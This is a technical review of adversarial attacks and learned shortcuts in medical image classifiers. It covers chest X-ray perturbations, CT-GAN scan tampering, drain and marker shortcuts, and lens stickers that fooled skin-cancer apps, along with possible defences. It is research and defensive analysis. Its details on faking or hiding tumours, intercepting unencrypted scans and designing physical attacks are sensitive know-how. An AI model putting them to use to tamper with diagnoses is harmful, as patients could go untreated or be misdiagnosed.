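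*Adversarial attacks on medical machine learning* (Finlayson, Bowers and colleagues, 2019), a policy article in *Science*, moved the emphasis from images to billing. It describes how doctors already choose billing codes that an insurer's software is likely to accept. For example, the Endocrine Society's website advised doctors treating patients with obesity to bill for the conditions that make up metabolic syndrome instead of the syndrome itself, because insurers would probably refuse a claim for the syndrome. The article reported that nobody had yet found a more advanced adversarial attack in health care.

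The lead author, Finlayson (2019), was even more cautious about images. In *FAQ on Medical Adversarial Attacks Policy Paper*, he wrote that attacks on medical imaging were not "that realistic today", because he could find no insurer or regulator that used image models for approvals. He expected many doctors to be more comfortable rotating an image, or submitting the most favourable of several genuine ones, than sending a fake. He also thought attacks meant to injure patients were unlikely, because methods for hacking pacemakers had existed for more than a decade and few people seemed motivated to use them.

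### Diseases that occur together and labels in dispute

Later critics accepted that the attacks work in a laboratory but questioned what the scores mean for a hospital. In *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness of Chest X-ray Classification* (2023), Ghamizi, Cordy and colleagues reviewed 16 peer-reviewed studies from 2018 to 2021. Each study used a single collection of chest X-rays. Nine reduced the task to two answers, such as "healthy" and "diseased", and eleven tested only white-box attacks.

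A chest X-ray can show several diseases at once. Infiltration (fluid or other material in the lung tissue) often occurs with atelectasis, a partial collapse of the lung, but rarely with pneumothorax. Ghamizi and colleagues argue that confusing two diseases that commonly occur together does less harm than confusing two that rarely do. A plain attack success rate counts both errors equally. Radiologists also disagree about the correct labels, so an answer that one radiologist considers a successful attack may be right according to another.

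Ghamizi and colleagues then ran their own PGD attacks on models that predict 18 labels. Under attack, one model's top label was still correct for 15% of the images, and another's for 1%. The best model's top three predicted labels overlapped with the true ones by 36% on average. They concluded that earlier reports of a 100% success rate are "far from true".

Their figures only weakly support this. The tables don't include scores for the same images without an attack, and a model that picked three of the 18 labels at random would have an overlap of 17%. The scores also barely varied between surrogates, so either the attacks transferred almost perfectly or they had little to do with the low scores. Top-label accuracy rose when the researchers allowed larger changes to the image. They suspect their attack took too few steps, in which case a better one would have done more damage.

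In a second, more informative experiment, the researchers aimed the attack at diseases that rarely occur together with the one in the image. The most resistant model's top-label accuracy fell from 14% to 3%, so the attack was stronger when it used medical knowledge, which the critics had found missing from earlier studies.

The disagreement over labels may also help an attacker. Finlayson and colleagues pointed out in 2018 that a fraudster could alter only borderline cases, where no expert reviewer could prove the model's answer wrong.

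### Attacks without the hospital's model

Most attackers would not have a copy of a hospital's model. In *Adversarial Attack Vulnerability of Medical Image Analysis Systems*, Bortsova, González-Gonzalo and colleagues (2020) considered black-box attacks, which don't require such a copy, the most realistic kind. They measured how much these attacks depend on the surrogate, the substitute model used to create them. They wrote that no earlier study of medical models had explicitly stated a threat model, which describes what the attacker wants, knows and can do.

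On chest X-rays, they attacked classifiers that they had trained from scratch, using small changes to every pixel:

| Surrogate | AUC of the target |
|---|---|
| No attack | 0.75 |
| Same network design, same training images | 0.48 |
| Same design, different images | 0.56 |
| Different design, same images | 0.64 |
| Different design, different images | 0.65 |

As a control, the researchers shuffled the perturbation's pixels, and the AUC stayed at 0.75. The damage therefore came from the pattern rather than the amount of noise. When the surrogate differed in both respects, the attack lost nearly two thirds of its effect, even though both sets of training images came from the same collection. Another hospital's X-rays would probably differ more.

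Attacks transferred better when the attacker's model and the target model had both been pretrained on the same everyday photographs. The target's AUC then fell from 0.78 to 0.31 if the two models had the same architecture, and to 0.50 if they had different ones. In Finlayson and colleagues' black-box test, the two models had the same architecture, the same pretraining and the same source of training images. Their 9.7% result therefore comes from conditions that favour the attacker, although Bortsova and colleagues did not test patches, which may transfer differently.

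Bortsova and colleagues recommend that developers keep the design of a medical model private and rely less on public images and standard networks, provided that accuracy doesn't suffer much. They also found that the perturbations were easier to see in X-rays than in retina photographs or microscope images. They judged this by an image-similarity score and their own visual inspection, and they suggest a blinded study with medical experts as a better test.

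### Altering the scan itself

Someone who can change a file between the scanner and the model may not need an adversarial example. In *CT-GAN*, Mirsky, Mahler and colleagues (2019) added false lung tumours to CT scans and removed real ones. They used a generative adversarial network, which trains one network to produce images and a second to detect the fakes. The first network filled in a small region of the scan to match the surrounding anatomy.

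Three radiologists read 80 scans without knowing that the researchers had altered 60 of them. They diagnosed cancer in 89 of 90 readings of scans with added tumours, and found none in 81 of 90 readings of scans from which the researchers had removed it. Software that had won a competition for lung cancer screening flagged all 30 scans with added tumours and missed the cancer in 26 of the 30 others. (Mirsky and colleagues write that the attack fooled the software completely, but their own table contains these four exceptions.)

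The researchers then told the radiologists about the attack and gave them 20 more scans. The radiologists still accepted at least 60% of the added tumours and missed nearly 90% of the removals, though there were only five scans of each kind. When the researchers used a cruder method, pasting real tumours into healthy scans, one of the radiologists recognised all ten fakes but also wrongly called three of ten genuine scans fake.

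This kind of tampering is clearly better for deceiving a radiologist than adversarial noise, because the radiologist will still read a noisy image correctly. It also requires no knowledge of the hospital's model. Mirsky and colleagues showed, with a hospital's permission, that an intruder could intercept unencrypted scans on its internal network.

In the fraud cases that Finlayson and colleagues describe, the attacker is often the clinic or company that supplies the image, and so doesn't need to break into a system. Bortsova and colleagues considered adversarial noise a more likely threat than realistic fakes, because fakes are hard to produce and control and need large training sets, whereas a small perturbation can't accidentally change the anatomy. The CT results make this argument less convincing, because Mirsky and colleagues trained their system on free public scans.

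### Diffusion-based attacks in 2026

Newer attacks combine the two approaches by using an image generator to fool a classifier. *CoRPA* (2025) changes the clinical findings in a radiology report and generates a chest X-ray to match. It is a black-box attack, and the *Survey on Adversarial Attack and Defense for Medical Image Analysis* (2023) found very few of these designed for medical images.

*Text-Guided Diffusion-Based Adversarial Attacks on Chest X-Ray Images* (Pal, Narayanan and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack that needs only the image and its labels. The attack adds noise to an X-ray, then reconstructs it with a diffusion model, a network that learns to produce images by removing noise. A short text prompt guides the reconstruction. The attack uses gradients from the classifier to adjust the numbers that represent the prompt, without changing the generator or the classifier.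 The reconstruction gradually changes until the classifier gives a wrong answer.

The attack lowered the AUC of three atelectasis classifiers from 0.68–0.79 to 0.39–0.56. For classifiers that predict 15 labels, the AUC fell from about 0.8 to 0.44–0.49.

A clinician compared the originals with the altered images and gave the same reading for 95.9% of the atelectasis set but only 73.8% of the multi-disease set. The attack changed the clinician's reading in about a quarter of the multi-disease cases, so the classifier may have been right to change its answer in those cases. Pal and colleagues acknowledge that several radiologists should repeat the assessment.

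Pal and colleagues also report that their attack did more damage than PGD, but their PGD was oddly weak. It lowered the AUC of one atelectasis classifier only from 0.76 to 0.75, whereas Finlayson and colleagues' white-box PGD reduced the AUC of all three of their classifiers to zero. The reported difference may therefore be due more to the settings than to the methods. Pal and colleagues did not test whether the altered images transfer to other models, and they describe malicious use as a theoretical possibility.

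Other work from 2026 suggests that the older attacks are fragile. In *Robust Detection of Directional Adversarial Attacks in Deep Neural Networks*, Malatyński and Jaworek-Korjakowska (2026) add a little random noise to an image and measure how much the model's prediction changes. A genuine image should keep roughly the same score, while an attacked one tends to return to its original label. Across chest X-rays, brain scans and retina photographs, this check flagged 94.8% of attacked images and 3.0% of genuine ones. Finlayson and colleagues had described adversarial examples as robust to random noise, but most of these evidently were not.

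If attacks are as rare in hospitals as they seem to be, nearly every alarm would still be false. An attacker who knew about the check could also try to design an image that keeps its wrong label despite the noise.

### What an object in the beam could reproduce

A digital signature checks the file more directly. The scanner signs each image, and any later change makes the signature invalid. Mirsky and colleagues call this the best way to detect tampering. The standard format for medical images already has a place for signatures, but as of 2019 Mirsky and colleagues had never seen a hospital system use them. In *Science*, Finlayson and colleagues propose a similar method, in which the hospital stores a short digital fingerprint of each image when it takes the image.

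Neither measure can reveal an object that was in front of the scanner when the image was taken. Finlayson and colleagues noted in 2018 that because one patch works on many images, it could be added before the image file is created. Their only example, which they did not test, is a patch on the lens of a camera used to photograph the eye. An X-ray machine has no such lens, so the equivalent would be an object between the X-ray tube and the detector, most likely on the patient.

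Such an object could not reproduce a digital patch exactly. A patch in a file replaces the pixels beneath it, while an object only adds attenuation to that of the body. In a hypothetical example, μx is 1.0 through the lung and 1.6 where a rib crosses it, and the patch requires 1.3 everywhere. The object would have to add 0.3 over the lung and remove 0.3 over the rib, but it cannot remove attenuation.

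Medical X-rays normally show dense areas as white, so an added object can brighten the image but can't darken it, at least before the software adjusts the contrast. A pneumothorax appears as a dark area because air has replaced lung tissue. An object on the skin can't create that appearance or restore the missing tissue, but it might still fool a classifier that relies on some other feature.

Scattered photons weaken the pattern further. If 100 units of direct radiation reach one point on the detector and 80 reach the next, the difference is 20%. If scatter adds 100 units to both, the totals are 200 and 180, and the difference falls to 10%. Hospitals often place a grid in front of the detector to absorb some of the scatter. The width of the X-ray source also softens edges, and the patient's breathing can blur them more. The review *Threats and vulnerabilities in artificial intelligence and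 agentic AI models* notes that physical attacks in general must also survive sensor noise, compression and any processing before the model. Broad shapes would probably survive these effects, but the fine detail of a digital patch might not.

Radiographers are another obstacle, because they ask patients to remove jewellery and other metal and usually look at the image before the patient leaves. They would probably repeat the X-ray if they saw an unexplained white shape over the lungs, and a radiologist would notice it too. A pacemaker or a tube would attract less attention because staff expect to see them.

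Hospitals position patients in standard ways, which favours the attacker. An object in a chest X-ray would vary less in angle than one in a suitcase, and this matters because Liu and colleagues' printed objects lost much of their effect when they moved.

Those baggage tests show that an optimised shape can still work as an attack when a real object is X-rayed. Liu and colleagues described X-Adv in 2023 as the first study of physical attacks in X-ray imaging. As of December 2026, no published study appears to have tested an optimised physical object on a medical X-ray classifier, so it is unknown how much of the pasted patches' effect a real object would reproduce.

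## Markers, tubes and labels that sway medical X-ray models

Several studies have found that objects routinely present in medical X-rays can change a model's output, even though nobody put them there for that purpose. Radiographers place metal letters beside the patient to mark left and right, and very ill patients have tubes and wires in or on the chest. Objects optimised to fool medical X-ray classifiers may be untested.

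Markers, tubes and labels can sway a model when they accompany a disease in the training data, because the model can learn to use them as a shortcut. The best-known example is the chest drain, a tube that doctors insert to let air out after a pneumothorax (collapsed lung). Many hospital X-rays labelled "pneumothorax" show a drain, so a model can learn to detect the tube instead of the collapsed lung. But a patient who has just arrived with a collapsed lung doesn't have a drain yet.

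### How training creates a shortcut

The training loss depends on whether the model's answers match the labels, not on which pixels led to them. A drain is often easier to detect than the faint edge of a collapsed lung, so the model can lower its loss quickly by relying on the drain.

Kina and Petersen (2026), in *Prevalence calibration as shortcut mitigation*, explain the result through base rates. A model trained in the usual way learns how common the disease is among images with a drain and among images without one. It then starts from a different figure for each group. In simplified form, Bayes' rule gives:

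odds of disease = base odds × strength of the evidence in the lungs

The strength of the evidence is how many times more likely the lungs' appearance is with the disease than without it. Suppose 75% of patients with a drain have a pneumothorax, compared with 25% of those without. The base odds are then 3 with a drain and 1/3 without, and multiplying them by the strength of the evidence gives each patient's odds. A patient with a drain and healthy-looking lungs (strength 1/4) has odds of 0.75, or a probability of 43%. A patient without a drain but with suspicious lungs (strength 2) has odds of 0.67, or a probability of 40%. The model therefore gives the healthier-looking patient the higher score. Both probabilities are correct for the hospital that supplied the training data, so an ordinary test there would not reveal a problem.

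Kina and Petersen trained a network on about 2,300 chest X-rays with a similar imbalance. Three quarters of the patients with a pneumothorax had a drain, compared with a quarter of the others. The AUC was 0.995 on test images that showed both drain and disease or neither. On images that showed only one of the two, it was 0.226, far below chance, because the network usually rated healthy patients with a drain as more likely to have a pneumothorax than ill patients without one. The test set had only 100 images, but ten training runs gave similar results.

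### A pneumonia model that recognised the hospital

*Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia* (Zech, Badgeley and colleagues, 2018) covers 158,323 chest X-rays from three US sources: the National Institutes of Health (NIH), Mount Sinai Hospital and an Indiana network. The pneumonia rate was 34.2% at Mount Sinai but about 1% at the other two. Mount Sinai had many very ill inpatients and a more liberal standard for labelling images as pneumonia.

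A pneumonia model trained on NIH and Mount Sinai images together had an AUC of 0.931 on new images from the two hospitals and 0.815 on images from Indiana. When each hospital's images were scored separately, its AUC was only 0.805 for Mount Sinai and 0.733 for NIH. Models trained on one hospital alone did about as well on that hospital's images. The high combined score came largely from telling the hospitals apart, because Mount Sinai supplied 91% of the images with pneumonia and NIH supplied 80% of those without it. Ranking every Mount Sinai image as more likely to show pneumonia than every NIH image gave an AUC of 0.861.

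Another network identified the hospital for more than 99.9% of the images from these two sources. Heat maps, which show the parts of an image that contribute most to an output, often highlighted the metal token that marks the patient's side. Removing the token would not have hidden the hospital, because when the researchers divided NIH images into 49 regions, an average of 36 were each enough to identify the hospital with at least 95% certainty.

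To test whether unequal disease rates cause the shortcut, Zech and colleagues assembled five sets of 20,000 patients, half from each hospital. Every set had the same overall pneumonia rate of 5%, but the researchers varied how the cases were divided between the hospitals:

| Pneumonia rate at Mount Sinai | Pneumonia rate at NIH | AUC on new images from both | AUC on Indiana images |
|---|---|---|---|
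| 9.9% | 0.1% | 0.899 | 0.641 |
| 9% | 1% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 5% | 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 1% | 9% | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 0.1% | 9.9% | 0.849 | 0.683 |

The more strongly an image's hospital predicted pneumonia, the better the model scored on images from the same two hospitals. Its scores on the Indiana images fell as this link grew stronger, but they are uncertain because that collection had only 39 images with pneumonia.

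Training and testing in a single hospital doesn't remove the problem. A network could tell Mount Sinai's inpatient X-rays from its emergency-department ones without error, and pneumonia was more common among the inpatients. The two departments used scanners from different makers, and the hospital had stored the emergency images with black and white reversed.

Some shortcuts also work in other hospitals. Technicians take portable X-ray machines to patients who are too ill to leave their beds, and the images often carry the word "PORTABLE". In *What are radiological deep learning models actually learning?*, a companion essay to the study, heat maps suggest that this word raised a model's score for an enlarged heart. Because other hospitals also use portable machines for their sickest patients, testing the model at a second hospital might not expose this shortcut.

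### Swapping side markers in COVID-19 X-rays

Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, many researchers trained models on positive images from one source and negative images from another, so any consistent difference between the sources separated the two classes perfectly. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020) reproduced this set-up in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, using 408 positive images from a collection of published figures and web pages, and negative images from NIH. Their models lost about half of their predictive performance on X-rays from Spain.

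Heat maps again highlighted the side markers, which differed in style between the sources. To test whether the markers affected the model's prediction, the researchers swapped them between a positive and a negative image. As a control, they swapped 1,000 random patches of the same size.

They measured the effect in log odds, the natural logarithm of p/(1 − p), where p is the predicted probability of COVID-19. The positive image's log odds fell by 5.63, dividing the odds by about 280. The negative image's log odds rose by 13.85, multiplying the odds by about a million. According to the paper's p-values, none of the random swaps lowered the positive image's score by more, and only four raised the negative image's score by more.

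These figures come from one pair of images, so they show that a marker can have a very large effect but not how often it does. The patient's position mattered too. Shoulders tended to appear higher in the positive images, and when the researchers moved them higher in a negative image, the log odds rose by 6.57.

### Labels on arm X-rays

A year later, Paul Yi's team at the University of Maryland found a milder effect in arm X-rays, as Medical Xpress' *Deep learning for extremity radiographs confounded by labels* (2021) reports. The labels on these images show the side of the body, the initials of the technologist, or both. The team used 40,561 images to train three networks to separate normal from abnormal X-rays:

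| Input | AUC |
|---|---|
| Original images | 0.844 |
| Labels covered by a black box | 0.857 |
| Labels only, with the arm removed | 0.638 |

The model reached an AUC of 0.638 without any bones in the picture, so the labels carry some information about the diagnosis. Yi's team could not tell which aspect of the labels was responsible. Perhaps some technologists X-rayed injured patients more often than others did.

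The last result doesn't show how much the first network relied on the labels. Covering them in these test images raised its score slightly, so on balance they seem to have been a distraction. Heat maps support this, because the network's emphasis moved from the labels to the bones once the labels were covered.

### Chest drains and collapsed lungs

The drain shortcut matters more for patients because a pneumothorax can kill if untreated but is usually harmless once treated. *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging* (Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues, 2019) examined an existing classifier trained on NIH's public collection. A radiologist reviewing the classifier's errors noticed that many of the missed cases had no drain, and then labelled the test images for drains.

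The classifier's AUC was 0.94 for pneumothorax with a chest drain and 0.77 without one. The overall AUC of 0.87 mainly measured how well the model found patients whom doctors had already treated, because 80% of the pneumothorax cases in the test set had a drain.

*Detecting Shortcuts in Medical Images* (2022) found a smaller gap, with AUCs of 0.85 and 0.77. Such gaps don't prove that a model relies on the drain, because patients with drains may differ in other ways, such as the size of the collapse. *Slicing Through Bias* (2024) provides better evidence. Its classifiers predicted pneumothorax with higher confidence when a drain was present, even in patients without a pneumothorax, which a larger collapse can't explain.

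The problem persists in newer models that learn from X-rays paired with written reports. Sourget, Restrepo and colleagues (2025) tested six of them in *Fairness and Robustness of CLIP-Based Models for Chest X-rays*. Five did better on pneumothorax cases with drains than on those without, by 0.09 to 0.30 on an adjusted precision-recall score. The sixth, CXR-CLIP, did not, but it also did no better than chance at detecting pneumothorax in another collection, so it is not much of an exception.

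Pedersen, Sydendal and colleagues (2026), in *Look What the Probes Dragged In!*, studied the image network of one of the six, MedCLIP, and found a gap of only 0.028 (0.840 with drains, 0.812 without). But they appear to have split both the healthy and the ill patients by drain. A drain can't help the model rank patients who all have one, so this comparison could miss a strong shortcut. Many of the drain labels also came from software. When Pedersen and colleagues inspected five images by eye, three showed a drain but were labelled as having none.

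### Editing images to expose shortcuts

A cleaner test changes only one feature of an X-ray. *Fast Diffusion-Based Counterfactuals for Shortcut Removal and Generation* (2023) uses an image generator to add or remove pacemakers and chest drains without changing the disease. If the classifier's answer changes, the device caused the change, provided the generator altered nothing else.

That condition can fail. When *PRISM* (2025) used an editor to remove an enlarged heart from X-rays, the editor also removed the pacemaker, although it kept other tubes and electrodes. Pacemakers are common in patients with enlarged hearts, and the editor had apparently learned to associate the two, which is the same association it could have helped to expose in a classifier.

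Cooke, Jung and colleagues (2026), in *RoentMod*, looked for a different kind of shortcut, in which one disease raises a model's score for another. Their editing tool adds a disease to a real chest X-ray from a short text prompt. Two radiologists assessed 800 edited images and judged about 93% realistic. For the six diseases kept for testing, the requested disease was visible in 89% to 99% of cases.

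They then ran four existing models on X-rays without any findings, before and after adding a disease. In all four models, adding one disease changed the scores for others. Ark+ was the least affected, but adding a lung mass still raised its scores for other diseases by 20 to 58 percentile points.

Some of these score changes may have been correct. The radiologists saw an enlarged heart in 35% to 50% of the images made for most of the other conditions, so a model was often right to raise its score for one. That hardly explains why adding fluid in the lungs also changed the score for a hernia.

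### Why a shortcut matters to an attacker

Unlike adversarial patches, the markers and drains in these studies were not optimised or intended to fool a model. Radiologists can usually see and recognise them, and would not diagnose a pneumothorax from a drain beside a healthy lung.

A shortcut also gives an attacker less control. It moves the score only in the direction learned from the training data, and clear evidence in the lungs may outweigh it. But the attacker doesn't need to optimise anything, because the object is already known to change the output. Models of different designs can also share a shortcut because it comes from the data, as the drain results show, whereas Bortsova and colleagues' optimised perturbations lost much of their effect on a different design.

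However, all the edits described here were made to image files, without X-raying a patient again. DeGrave and colleagues pasted in the markers, and the generators also worked on files. A pasted marker may look much like a real one made of dense metal, since so little of the beam gets through the metal, but scanner software can also change the brightness of the whole image in response to a real object.

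The drain comparisons used real objects in real X-rays, but doctors had chosen which patients received drains. An experiment could use real objects without this selection by X-raying a phantom, an artificial torso used to test scanners, with and without an object. No such test of these models seems to have been published.

### Covering, curating and retraining

Yi's team recommended that developers record labels as possible confounders and consider covering them during training. Covering a known label with a black box is easy and hides it completely, but developers can't cover a cue that nobody has noticed. In *Mask of truth* (2024), Sourget, Hestbek-Møller and colleagues trained a network on whole chest X-rays, then tested it with the lungs blacked out. It still detected fluid around the lungs with an AUC of 0.86. The AUC fell to 0.47 when only the lungs were visible, but was 0.91 when the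 visible area was a rectangle around them. Part of the drop may therefore come from the unfamiliar lung-shaped cut-out, or from the loss of useful detail at its edges.

Cropping an X-ray to the lungs may not hide its source, because the lung area can also carry traces of the scanner. In *Discovery of a Generalization Gap of Convolutional Neural Networks*, models still learned to recognise the source of COVID-19 images that had been cropped to the lungs.

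Removing labels with an image generator can be worse than leaving them in. For *Evaluating the Clinical Impact of Generative Inpainting on Bone Age Estimation* (2025), Matsuoka, Farina and colleagues prompted OpenAI's gpt-image-1 to remove labels from 200 X-rays of children's hands while preserving the anatomy. The generator made the bones look more mature. The average error of a model that estimates bone age rose from 6.3 to 30.1 months, and the AUC of a model that predicts sex fell from about 0.96 to 0.70. Matsuoka and colleagues describe the edits as confined to areas outside the hand, but they let the generator change the whole image. Covering labels with a plain black box avoids this risk as long as the box doesn't cover the anatomy.

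Better data can prevent a model from learning a shortcut. Zhang, Griner and colleagues (2023), in *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts*, compared two COVID-19 models trained on collections of similar size. One collection, COVIDx, combined images from different sources. The other came from a single health system, Henry Ford Health, where the positive and negative patients came from the same hospitals during the same months. The COVIDx model scored a perfect 1.00 on its own test images but only 0.57 to 0.61 on three outside collections. The Henry Ford model scored 0.78 on its own images and 0.75 to 0.79 on the same outside collections.

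Zhang and colleagues also devised a way to check a collection before training on it. They randomly split normal X-rays into two groups, changed the contrast or sharpness of one group, and trained a "detective" network to tell the groups apart. Since all the X-rays were normal, the network could learn only that change. The trained networks partly separated COVIDx's positive and negative images, with AUCs of 0.81 for contrast and 0.84 for sharpness, but were close to chance on the three outside collections. However, a detective network finds only the type of shortcut its designers suspected.

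A third remedy is to train on edited images, which weakens the link between a feature and a label. It resembles adversarial training, but the edits aren't chosen to mislead the model as much as possible. Cooke and colleagues trained a classifier on about 65,000 real X-rays and 136,000 synthetic ones. They report that in internal tests its AUC was 3–19% higher than that of a public classifier trained on the same NIH collection, and that in external tests it was 1–11% higher for five of six diseases. For fluid in the lungs, its AUC on NIH images was 0.90, compared with 0.77 for the public classifier. The two classifiers were trained in separate projects, so the edited images may not account for the whole gain.

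The new classifier was much less sensitive to unrelated diseases. But each edited image had been made to show one disease, and the classifier learned to underestimate a second disease when one was already present. Synthetic images may also carry a signature. Zhang and colleagues' contrast detective almost perfectly separated real X-rays from those made by RoentGen, the generator on which RoentMod is built. Most of the synthetic training images showed a disease, so a model could in principle learn to associate this signature with illness. The gains on real X-rays suggest that any such association did little harm.

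Kina and Petersen left the trained network unchanged and adjusted its scores separately for patients with and without a drain, so that both groups started from the same base rate. On images with only a drain or only the disease, the AUC rose from 0.23 to 0.73, which means the network had also learned something about the lungs. On images with both or neither, it fell from 0.995 to 0.73, because the drain no longer helped. The method works only if someone, or another model, first determines whether each new patient has a drain, and a mistake would lead to the wrong correction.

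## Physical attacks on skin-cancer image models

Researchers have tested optimised physical attacks on working medical software for skin cancer, but nobody seems to have done this for medical X-rays. Skin-cancer models use ordinary photographs or dermoscopic images, which a doctor takes through a magnifying lens held close to the skin. Both record visible light, so colour and surface texture help the model, and printed patterns that disappear in an X-ray image still show up.

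Skin classifiers are as easy to fool as other image models when the attacker can edit the image file. *CAMEO* (2026), a paper on training fairer skin models, reports that a one-step gradient attack with very small pixel changes cut one classifier's accuracy from 84.8% to 8.5%. The most resistant model in the same test scored only 27.2%. The paper suggests that the first classifier had learned shortcuts from fine background detail. Such fine pixel changes would be hard to reproduce with a real object, so physical attacks have to use coarser ones.

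### Attacks on the camera itself

Most physical attacks alter an object or add one to the scene. An attacker can also alter the camera, which affects every picture it takes. The survey *Physical Adversarial Attack meets Computer Vision* (2022) describes attacks that put a sticker or a coloured film in front of the lens. *Security of the Image Processing Pipeline for Camera-based Sensing in Autonomous Vehicles* (2024) also covers light strong enough to saturate the sensor. This blinds the camera but doesn't make the model produce any particular output.

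The lens sticker comes from *Adversarial camera stickers* (Li, Schmidt and Kolter, 2019). The researchers had full access to their target, a standard classifier of everyday objects. Like the toaster sticker, the lens sticker had to work on average over many pictures, but it stayed in the same place in each picture while the objects, angles and distances changed.

A camera can't focus on its own lens, so a mark on the lens appears as a faint blur. Li and colleagues measured how real marks look in photographs and limited their search to patterns the camera could record. Without this limit, one digital pattern made the classifier give a chosen wrong label to 83% of street signs, but it was conspicuous and impossible to print. Printable patterns succeeded on 33% of street signs, averaged across 50 different wrong labels. The success rate of a digital attack can therefore greatly overstate how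 well a physical version would work.

The researchers then filmed a keyboard, a street sign and a coffee mug through printed stickers. Over five videos of 1,000 frames each, the classifier gave the chosen wrong label in about 52% of frames and the correct one in 27%. Neighbouring frames are nearly identical, so the videos are much weaker evidence than 5,000 separate photographs would be. Choosing the wrong label in advance provides a kind of control, because a dirty lens can cause errors but would hardly ever make a classifier label a street sign "guitar pick", as this one did in 60% of the frames in one video.

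### Surrogates for apps with hidden models

In *Mobile applications for skin cancer detection are vulnerable*, Oda and Takemoto (2025) adapted the lens sticker to attack three apps: DermoApp, SkiniveMD and Blemish Types. They call this the first demonstration of such a weakness in medical diagnostic systems under real-world conditions. Kügler and colleagues had already tested dermoscopy models in 2019 against physical changes to the scene, so the study is new mainly because it attacked apps that anyone could download.

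The apps' models were hidden, so Oda and Takemoto trained 11 surrogates on a public collection of skin images with seven diagnoses. For each surrogate, they searched for one pattern that caused as many errors as possible across the collection, then tested it on the other ten surrogates. A pattern that fools networks of several designs is more likely to also fool an app's model. The attack was untargeted because each app uses its own list of diagnoses.

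In these digital tests, the patterns caused errors on 27% to 94% of images when the surrogate and target networks were different. Random patterns gave error rates of 15% to 25%, about the same as the networks' ordinary error rates. Patterns from the best two surrogates averaged error rates of about 83% on the other networks, compared with about 44% for the worst two.

One of the two transformers had an error rate below 50% whichever surrogate the researchers used, but it may be less robust than this suggests. The pattern they designed on that network itself caused errors on only 31% of images, while a pattern designed on another network reached 48%. An attack with full access to the network should do at least as well as one designed on another network, so the search for a pattern had probably got stuck.

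### What happened to the apps

To avoid involving patients, the researchers displayed images from the same public collection on a monitor and photographed them through the apps. Half or more of the images for each app showed melanoma, and the rest showed ordinary moles. These are the shares that each app labelled wrongly, using the sticker from the surrogate that had transferred best in the digital tests:

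| App | Melanomas, no sticker | Melanomas, sticker | Moles, no sticker | Moles, sticker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DermoApp | 33% | 83% | 8% | 6% |
| SkiniveMD | 60% | 85% | 25% | 25% |
| Blemish Types | 15% | 60% | 15% | 10% |

The paper's summary gives success rates of 50–80% for melanoma images, but those rates include images that the apps mislabelled even without a sticker. SkiniveMD mislabelled 12 of its 20 melanomas without one. Among the melanomas each app had labelled correctly, the sticker changed the label for 51 of 67 on DermoApp, 7 of 8 on SkiniveMD and 9 of 17 on Blemish Types. The DermoApp result is the most reliable because it has the most images.

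The scoring rule also affects the figures, because the researchers tried each image up to three times and, for DermoApp and Blemish Types, counted a single wrong answer as an error. Suppose a sticker raises an app's error rate on each photograph from 10% to 30%. If the errors are independent, the chance of at least one error in three tries rises from 27% to 66%. That is an increase of 39 percentage points, compared with 20 for a user who takes one photograph.

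Nearly all the errors this sticker caused were missed melanomas. DermoApp, which answers only "melanoma" or "not melanoma", flagged 67% of melanomas without the sticker and 17% with it, while its false alarms on moles stayed about the same. Most of the other stickers also raised DermoApp's false alarms. The largest rise was from 8% of moles to 26%, but even the sticker that caused it had a greater effect on melanomas, raising the share missed from 33% to 73%. The added false alarms give some support to Oda and Takemoto's warning that manipulated images could also burden health services with false positives.

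With the other two apps, a wrong label isn't always dangerous. If an app labels a melanoma as another kind of skin cancer, the attack counts as successful, but the user still has a reason to see a doctor.

### Was it the pattern or the film?

The researchers report no app tests with a blank sticker or a random pattern as a control. The digital tests included random patterns, but they couldn't show how a layer of film affects a real camera's focus, exposure or colours. Different films gave similar success rates in preliminary tests, so the researchers concluded that the pattern probably matters more than the film. However, every film may have had some effect of its own.

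In the paper's own results, performance in the digital tests barely predicted performance on the apps, which suggests that the optimised pattern doesn't explain all of the errors. The paper says that the best digital surrogate also did best physically, but this is true only for SkiniveMD. On DermoApp, the most effective sticker came from one of the two worst digital surrogates. It caused errors on 86% of melanomas, and the error rates for all 11 stickers were between 70% and 86%.

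Second, the apps made different errors from the surrogates. In the digital tests, the patterns pushed most images towards the label "vascular lesion", a mark formed by blood vessels. One network labelled only 14% of moles correctly under attack. Blemish Types, an app that also chooses among seven diagnoses, still labelled 90% of moles correctly with the sticker on. According to Oda and Takemoto, the stickers also corrected some earlier errors by changing the answer to "mole".

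The stickers clearly changed the apps' answers, but it is uncertain how much of this came from optimising the pattern. A film that slightly blurs the image or shifts its colours might make a melanoma look more like an ordinary mole to a model, whatever the film's pattern. Repeating the app tests with a randomly patterned sticker would mostly settle this. Li and colleagues' result is easier to interpret because they chose a specific wrong label.

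The conditions may also have favoured the attack. The test images came from the same collection as the surrogates' training images, and a photograph of a monitor differs from a photograph of skin. Without a sticker, DermoApp's accuracy was 75%, while its developer reports 97%. The researchers describe the stickers' effect as imperceptible, but they don't report a test with viewers and mention subtle colour shifts in their example photographs.

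### Which results could apply to X-rays

Each pixel of a colour photograph has three values, for red, green and blue, so an attacker can change the hue while leaving the brightness almost the same. A chest X-ray has only one value per pixel, so any change makes that pixel lighter or darker.

The coarseness of the lens patterns is more relevant to X-rays, because an object in the beam would also lose fine detail, and Li and colleagues showed that an attack can work without it. But their patterns and those of Oda and Takemoto used colour as well as brightness, and neither paper tested the two separately. Repeating the digital tests with grey patterns on greyscale images would be an easy way to estimate how much of the effect might survive in an X-ray.

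In *Beyond Attack Success Rate*, Curl, Ampomah and colleagues (2026) used the same digital attacks on skin images and chest X-rays. Among convolutional networks, an older design than transformers, attacks designed on one model succeeded on another 95% of the time for skin images and 53% for chest X-rays. This difference is only weak evidence that real diagnostic models for X-rays are harder to attack through a surrogate, because the networks were trained on everyday photographs with no medical training, so they couldn't diagnose either kind of image.

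A phone's camera is also easier to tamper with than the sensor of an X-ray machine. Anyone who handles the phone can put a sticker on the lens, which then affects every photograph until someone removes it. The X-ray sensor is inside equipment that staff control, so a passenger or patient can usually alter only what goes into the beam, and only for that scan. Even someone who could reach the sensor might achieve little with a fixed mark, because digital X-ray systems commonly use images taken with nothing in the beam to correct for uneven sensors, and that correction could also remove a constant shadow.

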